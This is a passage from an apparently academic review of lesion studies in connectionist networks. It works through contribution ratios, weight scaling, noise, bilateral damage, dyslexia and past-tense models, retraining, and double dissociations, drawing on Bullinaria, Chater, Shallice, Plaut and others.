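A contribution of 3 is decisive when the sum is 2.5 but fairly unimportant when it is 10. A high ratio of contribution to sum may therefore mean that the hidden unit is powerful, or only that the response has a narrow margin. Because rare exceptions tend to have narrow margins, a hidden unit that contributes equally to a rare exception and a common regular item has a higher ratio for the exception. This higher ratio does not show that the unit is specialized for exceptions. Distinguishing the two explanations requires looking at the contribution and the sum separately.

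A change of sign is also a lenient definition of an error. If a correct response requires a sum beyond 2.2 or −2.2, a deletion causes an error as soon as it uses up the margin, which happens when

C > 1 − 2.2 / |S|

In the four-unit example, the sum is 2.8 and the limit is 0.21, so removing unit 3, whose ratio is 0.43, causes an error. For a sum of 10, the limit is 0.78. Counting only ratios above 1 misses many deletions that would cause an error under the stricter rule, especially for responses with narrow margins.

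If a response counts as correct only when every output is correct, removing a whole hidden unit can make the response wrong even if nine of ten outputs remain correct.

### How the ratios change with network size

The ratios for one output unit add up to 1 if the bias is included, so their average falls as the network grows. It is 1/31, or about 0.03, with 30 hidden units and about 0.01 with 100. A network is distributed only if the individual ratios are small. A low average does not guarantee this, because large positive ratios can cancel large negative ones. Ratios of 5 and −4, for example, also add up to 1. The individual ratios therefore have to be measured.

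Bullinaria trained networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on a mixture of regular and irregular mappings, then plotted 10,000 typical ratios of individual contributions to output sums from each. Very few ratios were above 1 in the larger network, but many contributions in the smaller one were much larger than the sums they fed into, so deleting them would make the outputs fluctuate wildly. All these ratios came from frequent regular items. Ratios for rare irregular items were probably larger, since their output sums were smaller.

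Bullinaria and Chater had earlier counted how many patterns in a simple model had at least one ratio above 1. Bullinaria reports that the proportion of such patterns fell from 100% in networks with the minimum number of hidden units to zero in those with more than about 150. The proportions of patterns with a ratio above 0.5 or above 0.3 also fell as the networks grew. A network with no ratio above 1 can still have some above 0.3, so it may withstand any single deletion but not every combination of four.

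A pattern counts toward the 100% figure if even one of its ratios is large, so the figure means that every pattern has at least one damaging single deletion, not that any lesion would ruin every pattern. A network with 30 hidden units and 10 outputs has 300 ratios per pattern. If one ratio in a hundred were above 1, scattered at random, about 95% of patterns would have at least one such ratio, but deleting a randomly chosen connection would reverse an output for only 1% of patterns.

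Bullinaria found it worrying that a reasonably robust and distributed network needs tens, if not hundreds, of times the minimum number of hidden units. By this standard, his reading network, with about ten times the minimum, was only just large enough. He and Chater used the ratios mainly to check whether a network was large enough that its lesion results were not just small-network artefacts.

### Scaling weights as a substitute for random removal

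Few modellers in the 1990s had the computing power to use networks with hundreds of times more units than necessary. Bullinaria suggested multiplying all the weights in a small network by the same factor instead, to approximate the effect of random removal in a large one.

The approximation works because random removal has a predictable average effect. Suppose that an experimenter deletes each hidden-to-output connection with probability q, and that the contributions to an output unit total T. On average, the lesion leaves a proportion 1 − q of the total:

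average S′ = b + (1 − q)T

Multiplying these weights by 1 − q gives exactly the same sum, without any randomness. Individual random lesions vary around the average, with a variance of

q(1 − q)(c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ²)

If n equal contributions make up the total T, and each connection is lost with probability q, the standard deviation of the sum after damage is T√(q(1 − q)/n). For example, if an output unit has a bias of 0, a total of 10 and a 20% chance of losing each connection, the average sum after damage is 8. The standard deviation is 2.0 with 4 hidden units but only 0.4 with 100, so in the larger network almost any random lesion has nearly the same effect on the sum as multiplying the weights by 0.8.

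Bullinaria made the same argument but left out the variance. In a large distributed network, random removal reduces the number of contributions but hardly changes their mean, so the total shrinks in proportion to the number removed. He also suggested that each hidden unit could stand for a group of real neurons, with scaling down its weights representing the loss of some of them. But he warned that scaling uses diffuse damage to imitate focal damage, and that modellers should remember which kind they meant to simulate.

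The approximation can fail even when there are many units. If 50 hidden units contribute 2 each and another 50 contribute −1.9 each, their sum is 5. Deleting 20% of the units at random leaves a sum of 4 on average, but the standard deviation is 7.8, so a single lesion can easily reverse the answer. Scaling the weights by 0.8 always leaves 4. The approximation requires each contribution to be small relative to the output sum, and the ratios measure this.

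The result also depends on whether the bias is scaled. In the four-unit example, halving only the weights gives 1.9 − 1.0 = 0.9, which is also the average result of deleting each connection with a probability of one half. Halving the bias as well gives 1.4. Bullinaria treated biases as weights and scaled them too.

Scaling can also hide errors that removal would cause. If a network's answer is its most active output unit, multiplying all the output layer's weights and biases by the same positive factor cannot change the answer, because the order of the sums stays the same. Random deletions can change that order and therefore the answer.

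Bullinaria's reading network chose its answers in this way, and he scaled the weights and thresholds of both layers, so all the errors had to come from the hidden layer. Scaling down the weights into a hidden unit moves its activation towards 0.5, the sigmoid's value for a sum of 0. If the output weights keep their original values, each output sum then moves towards half the total of its weights, minus its threshold. These end points averaged −50.3, with a standard deviation of 10.2. All the sums therefore fell roughly in parallel, and the words closest to a boundary between two sounds tended to cross it first. Removing hidden units reduces the output sums by deleting terms. Both kinds of damage tend to affect responses with narrow margins first, but for different reasons.

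In later simulations, Bullinaria found that the relative rates at which regular and irregular items failed depended on whether he removed hidden units or connections. Weight scaling cannot reproduce both patterns, so it is safer for predicting the average course of damage than a particular difference between tasks.

### Input weights, noise and zero activation

The contribution ratio predicts the effect of deleting a hidden unit or one of its output connections. Damage between the input and hidden layers changes a hidden unit's activation, which can move in either direction. Suppose a hidden unit receives a total input z, so its activation is h = g(z), where g is the sigmoid. If an experimenter deletes an input connection with weight v that carries an input x, the output sum changes by

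ΔS = w[g(z − vx) − g(z)]

where w is the hidden unit's weight to the output. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so the change cannot be larger than |w| × |vx| / 4. The activation also has to stay between 0 and 1, so the change cannot exceed |w| × h if the activation falls or |w| × (1 − h) if it rises.

In the second case, a unit's contribution can be a poor guide to the effect of damage. Unit 2 of the four-unit example has an activation of 0.2 and a weight of −2, so it contributes only −0.4. Suppose one of its input connections has a weight of −3 and an input of 1, which keeps its activation low. Deleting this connection raises the activation from 0.2 to 0.83 and lowers the output sum by 1.27, from 2.8 to 1.53. Removing the whole unit would have raised the sum to 3.2. Deleting the connection therefore has about three times the effect of removing the unit, in the opposite direction.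 It also affects every output unit to which the hidden unit connects, in proportion to the weights.

With random noise, one can predict only a distribution of outcomes. If an experimenter adds Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of σ² to the hidden-to-output weights, the average output sum stays the same, and its variance is

σ²(h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²)

In the four-unit example, adding noise with a variance of 1 to the weights gives the sum a standard deviation of 1.36. The sum then has about a 33% chance of falling below 2.2 and a 2% chance of becoming negative. The sum's variance depends on the activations, not the weights, so a very active hidden unit can add a lot of noise even if its contribution is close to zero. If the noise is added to the activations instead, the variance depends on the squares of the weights.

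Bullinaria described the change that noise causes in output sums as a random walk, whereas removing connections makes the sums drift towards zero. Patterns that start near the limit for a correct response still tend to cross it first, so the margin is a useful guide to which responses are vulnerable to noise, even where the contribution ratio is not.

Another limitation is that deleting a hidden unit has the same effect on the output as setting its activation to 0, a value many units never have in the intact network. For example, in *Why bilateral damage is worse than unilateral damage to the brain* (Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues, 2013), every unit has a fixed bias of −2, so its activation without any other input is about 0.12. Suppose that unit 1 in the four-unit example has an average activation of 0.85 over all patterns. Removing it subtracts 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 from the output sum for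 the current pattern, while fixing its activation at the average subtracts only 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. The contribution correctly predicts the effect of deletion, but most of that effect comes from the loss of a nearly constant input.

### Comparing the predictions with damaged networks

Bullinaria's damage curves support the predictions on average. As he deleted more connections from a network with 100 hidden units, the mean output sums drifted towards zero, roughly reversing the pattern during learning. The items with the largest sums tended to be the last to fail. The curves were smooth because he averaged over many output units and items, and because the network had many more units than it needed.

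Neither of Bullinaria's chapters compares, item by item, the errors that the ratios predict with those that the damaged network makes, and neither mentions such a comparison when describing his 1995 work with Chater. The comparison would be trivial for the deletion of a single output connection, because the prediction is a subtraction and has to be correct. It would be more useful for random damage throughout the network. Someone could rank the items by their margins or largest ratios and test whether the ranking predicts which items fail first, including among items with the same frequency and regularity.

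Schapiro and colleagues did compare equations with simulated lesions at several levels of damage, but they too compared averages rather than individual errors. They asked whether the location of damage matters when its extent is the same.

### Damage to one side and to both sides

Damage to a brain region on both sides can be disastrous even when damage on one side has mild effects. The best-known case is the patient HM, who lost much of his memory in the 1950s after the surgeon William Scoville removed his hippocampus on both sides. Patients who had lost it on one side had much milder problems. The same is true of the anterior temporal lobes, which help to store the meanings of words and objects. Patients with semantic dementia lose tissue on both sides and gradually lose this knowledge. Those with damage on one side score normally or nearly so on comprehension tests, although Schapiro and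 colleagues cite a study in which such patients took two to three times as long as healthy people.

These comparisons do not show whether damage to both sides is worse because it is more extensive. In a network, an experimenter can equalize the extent by deleting, say, 50% of the connections on one side or 25% on each side. If the lesion affects only hidden-to-output connections and the sides contribute equally, contribution analysis predicts no difference in the average output sum, because each lesion removes a quarter of the total contribution.

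Schapiro and colleagues trained a network on the names, verbal descriptions and visual features of 48 objects in six categories. It had two pools of hidden units, one for each side of the brain, with dense connections within each pool and sparse ones between them. To test naming, they presented an object's visual features and took the most active name unit as the answer. To test word-to-picture matching, they compared the hidden activations produced by a name with those produced by each of eight pictures. They counted the answer as correct if the right picture produced the most similar activations.

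The experimenters then deleted connections into and out of the hidden units in ten trained networks. Lesions to both sides impaired both tasks much more than lesions of the same extent to one side, and the difference grew with the amount of damage. Even deleting all the connections on one side had a relatively small effect, especially after some retraining. Damage to the left pool affected naming more than damage to the right, because they had given the left pool more connections to the verbal units. But even damage to the left pool alone was less harmful than the same amount spread over both pools.

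This network had feedback, which makes its response to damage hard to analyse. Schapiro and colleagues therefore built a feedforward version. It had in effect a single hidden layer that they had divided into two halves, and the division made no difference to training. Lesions to both halves were still worse. To explain this, they analysed the similarity between the hidden layer's inputs when the network received an object's name and when it received its picture. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 when two patterns have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated:

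cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

When a fraction R of the connections into one half of the hidden layer survived in the simulations, the cosine for that half fell to about R times its original value, and the length of each pattern to about √R times. Both results follow if the weights from the active inputs are uncorrelated. The name and the picture use different connections, which the lesion deletes independently, so the average product a · b falls to R² times its original value. Each of the two lengths in the denominator falls to √R times its original value, so the cosine falls to R² / (√R × √R) = R times its original value.

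The similarity over the whole hidden layer depends on both halves, but a half with longer patterns has more influence. If the two halves start with patterns of equal length, and fractions R₁ and R₂ of their connections survive, the overall cosine is

[R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)] cos₁ + [R₂ / (R₁ + R₂)] cos₂

where cos₁ and cos₂ are the cosines of the two halves after damage. If both were 1 before the damage, they are now R₁ and R₂, so the overall cosine is

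(R₁² + R₂²) / (R₁ + R₂)

This formula gives the following values for lesions of equal extent:

| Share of all incoming connections deleted | Damage to both halves | Damage to one half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Damage to both halves distorts all the patterns and leaves the two halves with equal influence. Damage to one half distorts its patterns but also weakens them, so the intact half increasingly determines the result. With one-sided damage, similarity is lowest, at 0.83, when the lesion has deleted about 59% of the connections to the damaged half. Similarity then rises with further damage, because a distorted signal from that half lowers it more than no signal does.

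The simulated lesions closely matched these curves, including the recovery at high levels of one-sided damage. The equations describe average similarity, but the number of objects the network matches correctly also depends on how similar each name is to the wrong pictures. Schapiro and colleagues therefore also measured fidelity, the average cosine for matching names and pictures minus the average for mismatched ones. In the network without feedback, fidelity over the whole hidden layer was also higher after one-sided damage.

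A competing explanation is that both sides store copies of the same information, so damage to one side never destroys the only copy. Schapiro and colleagues tested this by removing whole hidden units from the network without feedback. Fidelity did not differ reliably whether they removed a given number of units from one half or split the same number between both halves, so the two halves were no more redundant with each other than each was within itself. This result also fits the prediction from contributions.

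In a network with feedback, removing units from one side did cause less harm than removing them from both sides. The surviving units lost input from the missing ones, and because most connections were within a pool, most of the distortion stayed on the damaged side. Schapiro and colleagues used 400 hidden units instead of 64 for this experiment because, they explained, smaller networks often distribute information unevenly, so removing one unit can cause large changes peculiar to that network. Bullinaria and Chater's ratios detect this problem.

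The explanation applies only if both sides take part in the task. If one side contributes nearly all of the output, damage to that side will be worse than the same amount of damage spread over both. The scoring also favours one-sided damage, because neither test requires a signal of any particular strength. The cosine ignores the lengths of the patterns, and in the naming test the most active name unit counts as the answer even if its activation is low. The result could be different if the output had to reach a fixed threshold. Suppose each half contributes 2 to an output sum, the bias is 0 and the threshold is 2.2. Disconnecting one half leaves the other half's contribution undistorted, but the sum falls from 4 to 2, which is below the threshold.

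## Graded damage to models of reading and language

The same disorder can be mild or severe. To imitate this range, modellers damage a network in small steps until it fails completely, and record its errors at each step. Each patient then corresponds to one of the intermediate steps. Reading disorders were an early test of the method because neuropsychologists had described them in detail, including the wrong words that patients say.

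### Deep dyslexia in an attractor network

People with deep dyslexia make semantic errors, such as reading "river" as "ocean". *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) reports that they also make errors based on a word's appearance or grammatical form, find some parts of speech harder than others, and read concrete words better than abstract ones. Nearly all known patients have all these symptoms, and neuropsychologists had little idea why. If visual errors came from damage to letter recognition and semantic errors from damage to the store of meanings, every patient would have to have at least two lesions.

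*Lesioning an 'attractor' network* (Hinton and Shallice, 1991) showed that a single lesion could cause both visual and semantic reading errors. The network converted a word's letters into a pattern of semantic features. Activation first ran from the letters to the semantic units, and feedback connections then adjusted the pattern repeatedly until it settled. Each word's meaning was an attractor, a stable pattern towards which similar patterns move. The starting patterns that end at an attractor make up its basin.

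In an invented version with one dimension of meaning, the attractors for "dog", "cat" and "cot" are at −5, 0 and 10. The basins meet halfway between them, at −2.5 and 5. The printed word CAT starts the network at 3, on the side towards "cot", because words with similar spellings tend to start close together. The intact network then moves to 0, which is the right answer.

| Damage | Start for CAT | Boundaries | Answer |
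|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −2.5 and 5 | cat |
| Forward connections | −3 | −2.5 and 5 | dog |
| Forward connections | 6 | −2.5 and 5 | cot |
| Feedback connections | 3 | −2.5 and 2 | cot |
| Feedback connections | 3 | 4 and 5 | dog |

Damage to the connections from letters to meaning, or to the feedback connections that form semantic attractors, can cause either visual or semantic errors. In *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1991) used the misreading of CAT as "cot" to explain why damage to the attractors causes visual errors, which is surprising because the feedback connections do not process letters.

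Hinton and Shallice damaged different parts of the network by severing connections, removing units or adding noise. The damaged network sometimes settled on a word that was similar in meaning to the right one but looked different. Many of its errors were mixed, with the wrong word similar in both meaning and appearance, as "rat" is to "cat". The pattern of errors typical of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder, appeared after damage to virtually any part of the network. After severe damage, the network's final pattern could still indicate the right category when it no longer identified the word, which resembles another reading disorder, semantic-access dyslexia.

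This makes it hard to infer the location of a lesion from the errors. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a lesion is at site X, given errors E, is

P(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / P(E)

If damage at every site X is equally likely to produce the mixture of errors E, then P(E | X) = P(E), so P(X | E) = P(X), and observing the mixture does not change the estimate of where the damage is. Differences in the proportions of errors might still help, but the obvious interpretation can be wrong. Damage at the semantic end, near the output, sometimes caused purely visual errors, and someone who saw only those errors would probably have looked for the lesion at the input end.

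### Surface dyslexia and words near a boundary

People with surface dyslexia read regular and invented words well but misread exceptions, usually by applying the common rule, so they might pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "tint". Bullinaria tested whether damage would produce this disorder in his reading network with 300 hidden units.

The network receives each letter and its neighbours through a window of 13 positions, with 26 letter units at each position. It has two groups of 38 output units, each with one unit per sound, because a letter such as the "x" in "box" can stand for two sounds. Silent letters produce none. If the sounds of a training word could line up with its letters in several ways, the program trained the network on the alignment that already gave the smallest error.

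Bullinaria damaged the network in six ways, increasing each form of damage in steps from zero until the network got nothing right. Five of them affected some types of words significantly more than others: scaling all the weights, subtracting a constant from them, adding noise to them, removing random connections and removing random hidden units. All five produced symptoms like surface dyslexia, but none produced anything like phonological dyslexia, in which patients can read familiar words but not invented ones.

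Weight scaling shows the mechanism most clearly. As scaling drives all the output sums towards similar end points, the correct sound's lead over its nearest rival shrinks. The sums do not fall exactly in parallel, and a small difference is enough to reverse a narrow lead. Suppose that damage reduces every lead to 40% of its original size and that the rival then gains another 3:

| Word | Correct sum | Rival sum | Lead | Lead at 40% | After the rival gains 3 |
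|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pint | 3 | −2 | 5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| tint | 8 | −9 | 17 | 6.8 | 3.8 |

In these invented figures, "pint" has crossed the boundary between the long and short "i" while "tint" has not. The error is a regularisation because the nearest alternative to an irregular sound is usually the regular one. In Bullinaria's network, the words that started close to the boundary included exceptions, regular words with irregular neighbours, and some words with two pronunciations, such as "wind". Rare words with strange spellings, such as "sieve", were also close to the limit for a correct response.

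The same mechanism explains why the network never developed phonological dyslexia. An invented word such as "wint" benefits from everything the network has learned about "tint", "dint" and "mint". In a half-trained reading model that Bullinaria studied, "wint", which the model had never learned, had an error of 0.000001, compared with 0.00022 for "tint" and 0.00296 for "pint". Damage that gradually reduces the margins should therefore affect "pint" long before "wint".

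Bullinaria also used the margins to predict how quickly healthy people read words aloud. In models where activation builds up over time, an output with a narrow margin takes longer to reach the level needed for a response. Rare exceptions should therefore be slowest, followed by rare regular words with irregular neighbours, then rare regular words without them. Word type should make no difference for common words. These predictions broadly agreed with experiments, and this support does not depend on damage.

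### What a network learns first and loses last

Bullinaria studied the order in which a damaged network loses what it has learned. The network had 10 input, 100 hidden and 10 output units, and it learned two sets of 100 regular items and two sets of 10 irregular ones. The output for a regular item was its input digits rearranged in a fixed order, while the outputs for irregular items were random. One set of each type appeared 20 times as often as the other.

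The network learned the frequent regular items first and the rare irregular ones last. Bullinaria found that the items learned early also tended to have the widest margins when training stopped, so they were usually the last to fail when he damaged the network.

The training rule explains why margins differ even after the network has learned everything. For one output unit, ignoring changes in the hidden layer and the influence of other items, a training step on an item changes its output sum by

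ΔS = k(t − y)y(1 − y)

where t is the target, y is the output and k depends on the step size and the hidden activations. If the target is 1, the expression multiplied by k is 0.125 when y is 0.5, 0.009 when y is 0.9 and about 0.0001 when y is 0.99. An item's progress therefore slows sharply once the network has learned it, but does not stop.

For large sums, 1 − y is close to e^(−S), so the step is close to ke^(−2S). Over many presentations, S therefore grows as half the natural logarithm of their number. Presenting an item 20 times as often adds only ½ ln 20, or about 1.5, to its sum. Agreement between items has a similar effect to repetition, so high frequency can compensate for irregularity.

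The order of loss did not depend on one training method. Adding weight decay, which keeps weights small, made the sums level off but preserved the differences between types of items. Bullinaria and Chater had also found regular items more robust with another learning algorithm and other sets of items, including one with 224 regular and 16 random items whose outputs used an error-correcting code.

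### Frequency mistaken for regularity

A 1993 model of the English past tense seemed to contradict this order. Virginia Marchman trained a network with 45 input, 45 hidden and 60 output units to produce past-tense forms from verb stems. After damage, it lost regular forms such as "walked", while irregular ones such as "went" were relatively unharmed. Marchman attributed this difference to regularity.

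Bullinaria pointed out that the network had seen irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. His own network had a comparable imbalance between its frequent irregular items and its rare regular ones, and it also learned the irregular items first and lost the regular ones more easily. Comparing all four sets separates the two influences:

| Comparison | What differs | More robust to damage |
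|---|---|---|
| Frequent regular and frequent irregular | Regularity | Regular |
| Rare regular and rare irregular | Regularity | Regular |
| Frequent regular and rare regular | Frequency | Frequent |
| Frequent irregular and rare irregular | Frequency | Frequent |
| Frequent irregular and rare regular | Both | Irregular, until damage is heavy |

Regular items are more robust whenever the frequencies match. Marchman's comparison was like the one in the last row, where frequency outweighs regularity. Bullinaria therefore accepted the result but attributed it to frequency.

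Marchman had good reason to present irregular verbs more often, since they are more common in English. But it is unclear how a word's frequency in English should determine how often a simplified network is trained on it. Seidenberg and McClelland's influential model of reading used the logarithms of word frequencies. A word that occurs 1,000 times is 100 times as frequent as one that occurs 10 times, but their base-10 logarithms are 3 and 1. Later and more successful reading models used the actual frequencies. The choice between these schemes may affect which words survive damage.

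Bullinaria trained a network on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied the ratio of their frequencies over five orders of magnitude. He found that he could produce any dissociation he wanted by choosing a suitable ratio. He advised being suspicious of models that match patients only when the frequencies are doubtful, and suggested using other evidence, such as reaction times and the ages at which children learn words, to constrain the choice of frequencies.

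### When the form of damage matters

Guest and colleagues showed that the similarity Bullinaria and Chater had found among forms of damage does not hold in every network. Their first case study concerned two diseases that impair knowledge of objects. Patients with semantic dementia usually lose knowledge of all kinds of objects, whereas patients with brain inflammation caused by the herpes simplex virus often have more trouble with living things than with artefacts. In 2007, Lambon Ralph and colleagues had proposed that both diseases damage the same system, but that semantic dementia "dims" representations while the viral disease "distorts" them. They simulated dimming by severing connections and distortion by adding noise to the weights.

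Their model has a central hub of hidden units connected to units for names, verbal descriptions and visual features. Guest and colleagues trained it on two sets of 48 objects, each described by 216 features. The first set came with a published version of the model, and the second followed a statistical template from the model's original description. For each set, they trained 20 networks and damaged each one ten times at every level of severity. To test naming, they presented an object's visual features for two cycles of activation, then removed them and let the network run for five more. The network's answer was the most active name unit, if that unit's activation was above 0.5.

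They then plotted naming accuracy against the severity of damage and measured the area between the curves for animals and artefacts. In this table of 95% confidence intervals, a positive number means that the network named artefacts better:

| Damage | First training set | Second training set |
|---|---|---|
| Severing connections | −0.001 to 0.007 | −0.022 to −0.016 |
| Noise on weights | 0.068 to 0.079 | 0.014 to 0.026 |
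| Removing hub units | 0.001 to 0.014 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
| Scaling weights | 0.007 to 0.014 | −0.017 to −0.011 |

Only the first set reproduced the contrast that Lambon Ralph and colleagues had reported. With the second, every form of damage except noise harmed the naming of artefacts more. Guest and colleagues generated 20 versions of the second set to check that this result was not due to chance. On average, the effects of severing and noise persisted, but the effects of removing units and scaling weights varied too much to distinguish from zero.

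In both training sets, animals resembled each other more than artefacts did and had more features. But animals averaged about 42 features in the first set and 36 in the second, while artefacts averaged about 25 in both. When Guest and colleagues raised the number of animal features in the second set to about the level of the first, they got the first set's results. Having many features and being easy to confuse had opposite effects on how well names survived severing. The general impairment seen in semantic dementia appeared only when the two effects balanced.

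The results also counted against the idea that damage dims representations. Between 43% and 54% of the weights in each part of the trained networks were positive, so severing connections at random removed inhibition about as often as excitation. Scaling the weights should dim representations more directly, but it favoured artefacts with one training set and animals with the other. The spacing of attractors could not explain this difference either, because the attractors for animals were closer together with both training sets.

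The second case study used Botvinick and Plaut's model of routine actions, which learned four ways of making coffee, each with 37 steps, and two ways of making tea, each with 20. At each step, the model receives input about the viewed object and the held object, and selects an action. Context units carry over its hidden activations from the previous step, so it can keep track of the task. Botvinick and Plaut had added noise to these units to imitate action disorganisation syndrome, in which patients leave out, repeat or insert actions in everyday tasks.

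Guest and colleagues trained 12 copies of the model and damaged them in five ways. Adding noise to the context units, adding noise to the weights, severing connections and removing context units all had equivalent effects. Mild damage mostly caused errors at the boundaries between subtasks, for example after adding sugar and before adding cream. More severe damage disrupted the actions within a subtask. The fifth method, scaling the weights, had no effect until the factor fell below 0.88 for coffee or 0.49 for tea, and then the model left out whole subtasks.

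After mild to moderate damage, the model tended to omit subtasks when making coffee and to insert unwanted ones when making tea. The two tasks are similar, but only coffee includes cream, so the model omits cream when it slips from the coffee sequence into the tea sequence and adds it when it slips the other way. This difference between tasks was the same for all four equivalent forms of damage.

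These results are compatible with Bullinaria's. He found that different forms of damage caused losses in a similar order but at different rates. If one group of items has much wider margins than another, a difference in rates will seldom change which group fails first. The order can change if two opposing influences nearly balance, such as frequency and regularity in his network or the number and similarity of features in the hub model.

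### Relearning after damage

Doctors and psychologists usually test patients after some recovery, whereas most modellers test a network immediately after damaging it. Bullinaria and Chater saw retraining create, abolish or reverse dissociations in networks with barely enough units, but it can also make a large difference in networks with more units.

Retraining on the original items usually strengthens the order of loss, because the items that are easiest to learn are also the easiest to relearn. If frequency and regularity conflict, however, it can change which group does better. In the following invented example, heavy damage has harmed frequent irregular items more than rare regular ones, but the frequent items recover faster:

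| Time of test | Frequent irregular items correct | Rare regular items correct |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the lesion | 55% | 70% |
| After brief retraining | 88% | 80% |
| After full retraining | 100% | 100% |

Brief retraining reverses the deficit, and full retraining removes it. If both groups had scored 60% immediately after the lesion, their different recovery rates would have created a deficit that the damage had not caused. Bullinaria warned that the direction of a dissociation could reverse in this way even in a single patient.

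In *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage*, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph (2005) asked whether recovery contributes to the pattern of surface dyslexia, in which patients have particular trouble with rare exception words. They damaged a copy of an established reading model and then retrained it, to compare patients to a recovering network instead of a freshly damaged one.

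Plaut (1996), in *Relearning After Damage in Connectionist Networks*, retrained a damaged network that imitated problems in reading words for meaning, in order to study rehabilitation. How well the network recovered, and how much the improvement spread to words outside the retraining set, depended on where the lesion was. According to *Connectionist modeling of relearning and generalization in acquired dyslexic patients*, retraining on words that were atypical of their category helped other words more than retraining on typical ones. This may be because atypical words together cover more of the category's features, including many that typical words share. The finding suggests that therapists might do better to start with atypical words, although that would need testing with patients.

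### From matching errors to mechanisms in the brain

A successful lesion study shows that a network with certain properties can produce a set of errors. Many modellers would like to conclude that the brain has those properties too. The publisher Routledge drew this conclusion in its summary of a book by Plaut and Shallice, saying that the similarity between damaged models and damaged brains supports the view that human cognition works on similar principles. In *Connectionist modelling*, McLeod, Plaut and Shallice (2001) were more cautious about a network that reproduced a paradoxical pattern of errors that people make when reading degraded words. They traced the network's errors to its attractors and suggested that normal reading "may involve" attractors too.

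How much support a match provides depends on whether rival explanations predict it too. If M is the model's account of the brain and R is a rival account, then observing errors E changes the odds between them as follows:

P(M | E) / P(R | E) = [P(E | M) / P(E | R)] × [P(M) / P(R)]

If both accounts make the errors equally likely, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the match does not favour either account. The loss of rare exceptions is weak evidence for any particular design, because many networks that learn by gradual error correction will have their narrowest margins on exceptions. The same caution applies to language models that researchers damage to imitate aphasia.

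Modellers can find which properties cause the errors by changing them one at a time. Guest and colleagues did this with the hub model by training a feedforward network on the same objects. This network had no feedback and therefore no attractors, but its knowledge of living things and artefacts still responded differently to severing and noise. Attractors may therefore be unnecessary for that result, although they were central to the original explanation. Guest and colleagues credit Plaut and Shallice with unusually systematic tests of this kind for dyslexia.

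A model's errors may also match patients' errors because of its training set. The coffee-making model reproduced patients' tendency to leave out actions, but largely because the only similar task it had learned had no cream. Guest and colleagues suggested that if it had learned many more tasks, inserted actions might outnumber omissions. They accepted the model as a proof of concept, since Botvinick and Plaut had mainly wanted to show that such a network could produce both normal and disordered action. A claim that the network's design implies the patients' errors would hold only if the model still produced those errors when trained on different sets of tasks.

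A mismatch can be more informative. The traditional theory of reading has separate routes for known words and for pronunciation rules. Bullinaria held that any network meant to replace this theory must at least be able to produce both surface and phonological dyslexia. His reading network did not meet this requirement, so on its own it cannot explain patients who read "pint" correctly but fail on "wint". The failure does not rule out networks as models of reading.

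## Double dissociations as evidence for separate modules

Patients with surface dyslexia lose the ability to read exception words, while those with phonological dyslexia lose the ability to read invented words. Many neuropsychologists see this double dissociation as evidence that people have two separate reading routes. They reason that if damage can impair task A but not task B, and B but not A, the system must have a part specific to each. Bullinaria and Chater add that the tasks may share much of their machinery, as long as each also has a component of its own.

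Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. Davies (2010) writes in *Double Dissociation* that Teuber wanted to know where the brain carries out each function, so he required that the two patients have lesions in different places. Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped this requirement because they were looking for components of the mind. An early double dissociation came from research on memory. HM, who had lost his hippocampus on both sides, could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. The leading theory at the time, that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, could not explain KF, so opinion shifted towards a model with another route to long-term memory.

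Experimenters can test this inference on networks because they can examine a network's structure directly. If a network without separate parts produces a double dissociation, the inference has led to a false conclusion. Shallice wrote in 1988 that nobody had yet obtained a strong double dissociation from two lesions in a "properly distributed network".

### Rules and sub-rules in a small network

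Bullinaria and Chater looked for double dissociations in their digit-copying network with 16 hidden units. Of the 256 possible input patterns, 224 followed the copying rule, and the other 32 followed the sub-rule of flipping the last three digits. These are the strongest dissociations they found in one typical network:

| Damage | Errors on rule patterns | Errors on sub-rule patterns |
|---|---|---|
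| Scaling all weights by one factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Scaling weights by random factors | 37.1% | 100.0% |
| Adding noise to weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |
| Removing hidden unit 1 | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing hidden unit 2 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one input connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing another input connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

Removing unit 1 mainly affected the sub-rule, and removing unit 2 mainly affected the rule. Each damaged network also did better than the other on one type of pattern, so the double dissociation was not a resource artefact. Scaling all the weights, by contrast, destroyed the sub-rule and spared the rule. Bullinaria and Chater found no evidence that this kind of damage could produce a double dissociation.

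A variant of cascade-correlation, which adds hidden units one at a time, gave similar results, although Bullinaria and Chater had thought this kind of algorithm might be more likely to produce modules. Removing one hidden unit caused errors on 8.0% of rule patterns and 50.0% of sub-rule patterns, while removing another caused errors on 50.0% and 18.8%.

They considered these double dissociations weak, especially those from lesions that mainly affected the rule. The networks had twice as many hidden units as they needed, but single units and connections still had a large influence on the output, so the networks were not properly distributed by Shallice's standard.

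Bullinaria and Chater also found dissociations in networks with completely random weights, which had learned nothing. Such a network should get about half the digits wrong for both types of pattern. They tested 10,000 cases and counted how often the difference between the two types reached various levels of statistical significance:

| Significance level | Cases expected by chance | Cases found |
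|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,491 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 806 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 293 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 85 |

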